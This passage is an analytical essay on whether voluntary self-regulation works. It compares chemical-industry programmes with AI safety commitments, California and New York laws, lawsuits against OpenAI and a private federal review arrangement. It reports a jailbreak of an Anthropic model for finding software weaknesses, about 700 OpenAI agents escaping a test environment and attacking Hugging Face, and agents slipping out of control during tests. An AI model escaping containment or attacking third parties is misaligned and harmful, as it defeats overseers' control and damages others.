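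Most of that estimate depends on a statistical adjustment. On average, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. But plants that inspectors visited often, and plants with middling records, were more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash therefore first modelled which plants would join, then estimated how those plants would have performed without joining. This is a reasonable way to deal with self-selection, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes the plants may have joined.

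| | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | ISO 14001, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | The members themselves | Outside auditors, every year |
| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion, never used | No clear mechanism |
| What the researchers measured | Toxic emissions | Time in breach of clean-air rules |
| Estimated effect on members | No faster improvement, possibly slower | About 25 fewer days in breach a year |

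### Audits, sanctions and the law behind them

The most visible difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care is that ISO 14001 required outside audits. Potoski and Prakash think these audits stopped companies from joining for the reputation and then neglecting the work. They do not attribute this effect to sanctions, because ISO 14001 seemed to have none for members that fell short. King and Lenox emphasise sanctions more, and concluded that "informed outsiders" may need to administer them. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The nuclear programme had fewer members and was backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant.

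The two views are easier to reconcile because the standard in the ISO 14001 study helped plants obey clean-air law, which inspectors could already enforce with fines. Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker. The studies also covered different industries, years and outcomes, so we cannot tell from them how much of the contrast is due to audits.

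In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later wrote more generally that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction, and the trade magazine Chemical Processing later described the programme's compliance and auditing features as mandatory.

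The AI commitments made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 look much like the original Responsible Care. Companies set their own thresholds and report on themselves, and nobody can expel them. ISO/IEC 42001 adds an outside auditor, but for most of its short life there have been few laws on frontier models that certification could help companies follow. The good result for ISO 14001 is therefore weak evidence that certification makes frontier models safer. The White House Accord of September 2026 also adds auditors but no penalties.

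The environmental studies also give reason not to read much into the higher compliance scores of companies that join industry bodies. The dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care, perhaps for protection. Among AI developers, the more careful companies may be the ones that join, in which case their higher scores would partly reflect how careful they already were.

### Before and after in AI

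No comparable study separates the effect of AI guidance from other causes, but the timing and details of some changes offer some evidence. The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best evidence that a document mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. That deadline explains why three competitors finished the same kind of document in the same fortnight, which no new law or accident does.

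The Seoul commitments explain less about why companies were willing to write safety frameworks at all. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, so other companies had examples to copy. California's legislature spent much of 2024 considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have made safety protocols compulsory, and the EU had just passed the AI Act. Companies that expected to need a framework soon anyway gave up little by promising one. Several signatories did not keep the promise, so it was not enough by itself. The commitments probably led several companies to write frameworks earlier than they otherwise would have, and in a common form.

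In May 2025, Anthropic followed its policy and applied stronger safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4, although it was not sure the model needed them. This case is harder to interpret. Developers can easily use uncertain evidence as an excuse to wait, and a written rule made that harder, which fits Anthropic's description of its policy as a "forcing function".

But Anthropic wrote the policy, so the same worries among its leaders and staff could have produced both the rule and the safeguards, and a company with those worries might have added filters without any rule. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat one of its products as highly capable in biology under a different policy. That is equally consistent with such policies working and with both companies noticing at about the same time that their models had become more dangerous. The safeguards also let Anthropic keep selling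 its model. When the policy might have required a pause, which would have been far more expensive, the company removed the requirement. The policy may have determined when Anthropic added protections it was willing to build, but it may have had much less influence on decisions that would have stopped its work.

In June 2026 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards again, this time in response to US government restrictions. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that let the model search for weaknesses in software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government responded on 12 June by barring people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos, a version without the safeguards, available only to trusted organisations. Anthropic could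 not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreaks, and restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic had called the jailbreak "narrow" and said that it helped attackers no more than other public models did, so the company was unlikely to have withdrawn its newest product voluntarily. This public disagreement makes the government's order a convincing explanation for the withdrawal. Most of the changes that followed guidance lack comparable evidence of what caused them.

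Official pressure also seems to explain some outside testing. In 2023 companies promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign agreements for government tests before release until May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory clearance for new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed such agreements in 2024 without that threat, so pressure cannot explain all of the testing.

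Accidents have changed developers' practice at least as much as advice has. In 2016, the IEEE committee recommended testing potentially unsafe systems in secure environments. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Earlier advice may have had some influence, since OpenAI already had test environments that it believed were isolated.

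### From guidance into law

Guidance can also work indirectly, by supplying the wording for a law, and California is the clearest example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of a later bill, SB 53, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. A year later he signed SB 53, which the lawyers Hirst and Hossain describe as the first American law regulating the developers of frontier models.

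SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practice. A company that ignores NIST or ISO guidance therefore has to address this publicly, which it didn't have to do before. Companies can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version with their reasons.

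California's frontier AI law clearly drew on voluntary practice, since by 2025 the legislature could require what most leading developers already did. This probably made the bill easier to pass, and it also meant that the companies had largely decided what the law would require of them. California might well have passed some law on frontier AI without their example, since SB 1047 had already reached the governor's desk, but that law would probably have been different.

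New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Once two large states require much the same document, a developer has little reason to stop publishing it, even if the promise it made in Seoul no longer matters.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act came first, and the code of practice followed as one way to comply with it. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike, comparing them could eventually show what the code adds to the law. If Meta ends up doing much the same as the signatories, the Act is probably the cause.

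A law can make a developer's published safety commitments enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company rated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. Those commitments had become legally binding a month earlier under California's SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). The accusation could have led only to bad publicity in 2025, but under the new law it could lead to a penalty if the state's attorney general agreed with it.

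### Promises as evidence in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both are much older than SB 53, which does not appear on the first page of the complaint.

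OpenAI's public statements are nevertheless central to the case. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company that describes its safeguards inaccurately may have deceived its customers, even if it had no duty to describe them.

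Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but disclosed only 27 of those cases to the public. An OpenAI spokesman said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

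Bonta wants orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if it counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

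OpenAI had made other promises to Bonta directly. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A third way for a safety practice to become compulsory, then, is for a company to accept it in exchange for something it needs from the state.

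Others have sued under the same kind of law. Four days before Bonta sued, campaign groups including Public Citizen filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

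These cases could make voluntary promises matter more, because a company that may have to defend a statement in court has a reason to make it true. It also has a reason to make fewer or vaguer statements, since a developer that has never claimed to monitor its agents cannot have lied about it. The nuisance claim partly addresses this problem, because it concerns the danger itself and would apply to a company that had promised nothing. SB 53 addresses it by making the framework compulsory.

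### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 4 August 2026, the US government agreed a voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, after President Trump ordered officials in June to create a way for the government to review frontier models before release. The administration decided not to publish the text, so outsiders cannot compare it with what companies do, as they can with all the documents above.

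Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reconstructed part of the rulebook from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. A developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before launch. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own employees have limited access. This would be unusually strict, because most safety frameworks say little about how a company uses an unreleased model internally. The arrangement reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined either term. Models with downloadable weights appear to be excluded, including the Chinese ones that worry officials most.

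Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in the open instead.

Officials have reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and a public list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. The June order allows officials to classify the process for deciding which models are covered, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. But secrecy about the thresholds and the list of covered models also hides the framework's effects. If a company releases a model a month later than expected, the cause may be the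 government's review, the company's own testing, or a shortage of chips. If officials find a flaw and the company fixes it, the public may never learn about the flaw. Publishing a list of the models submitted, with dates and any changes officials requested, would let outsiders begin to tell these explanations apart without revealing the tests.
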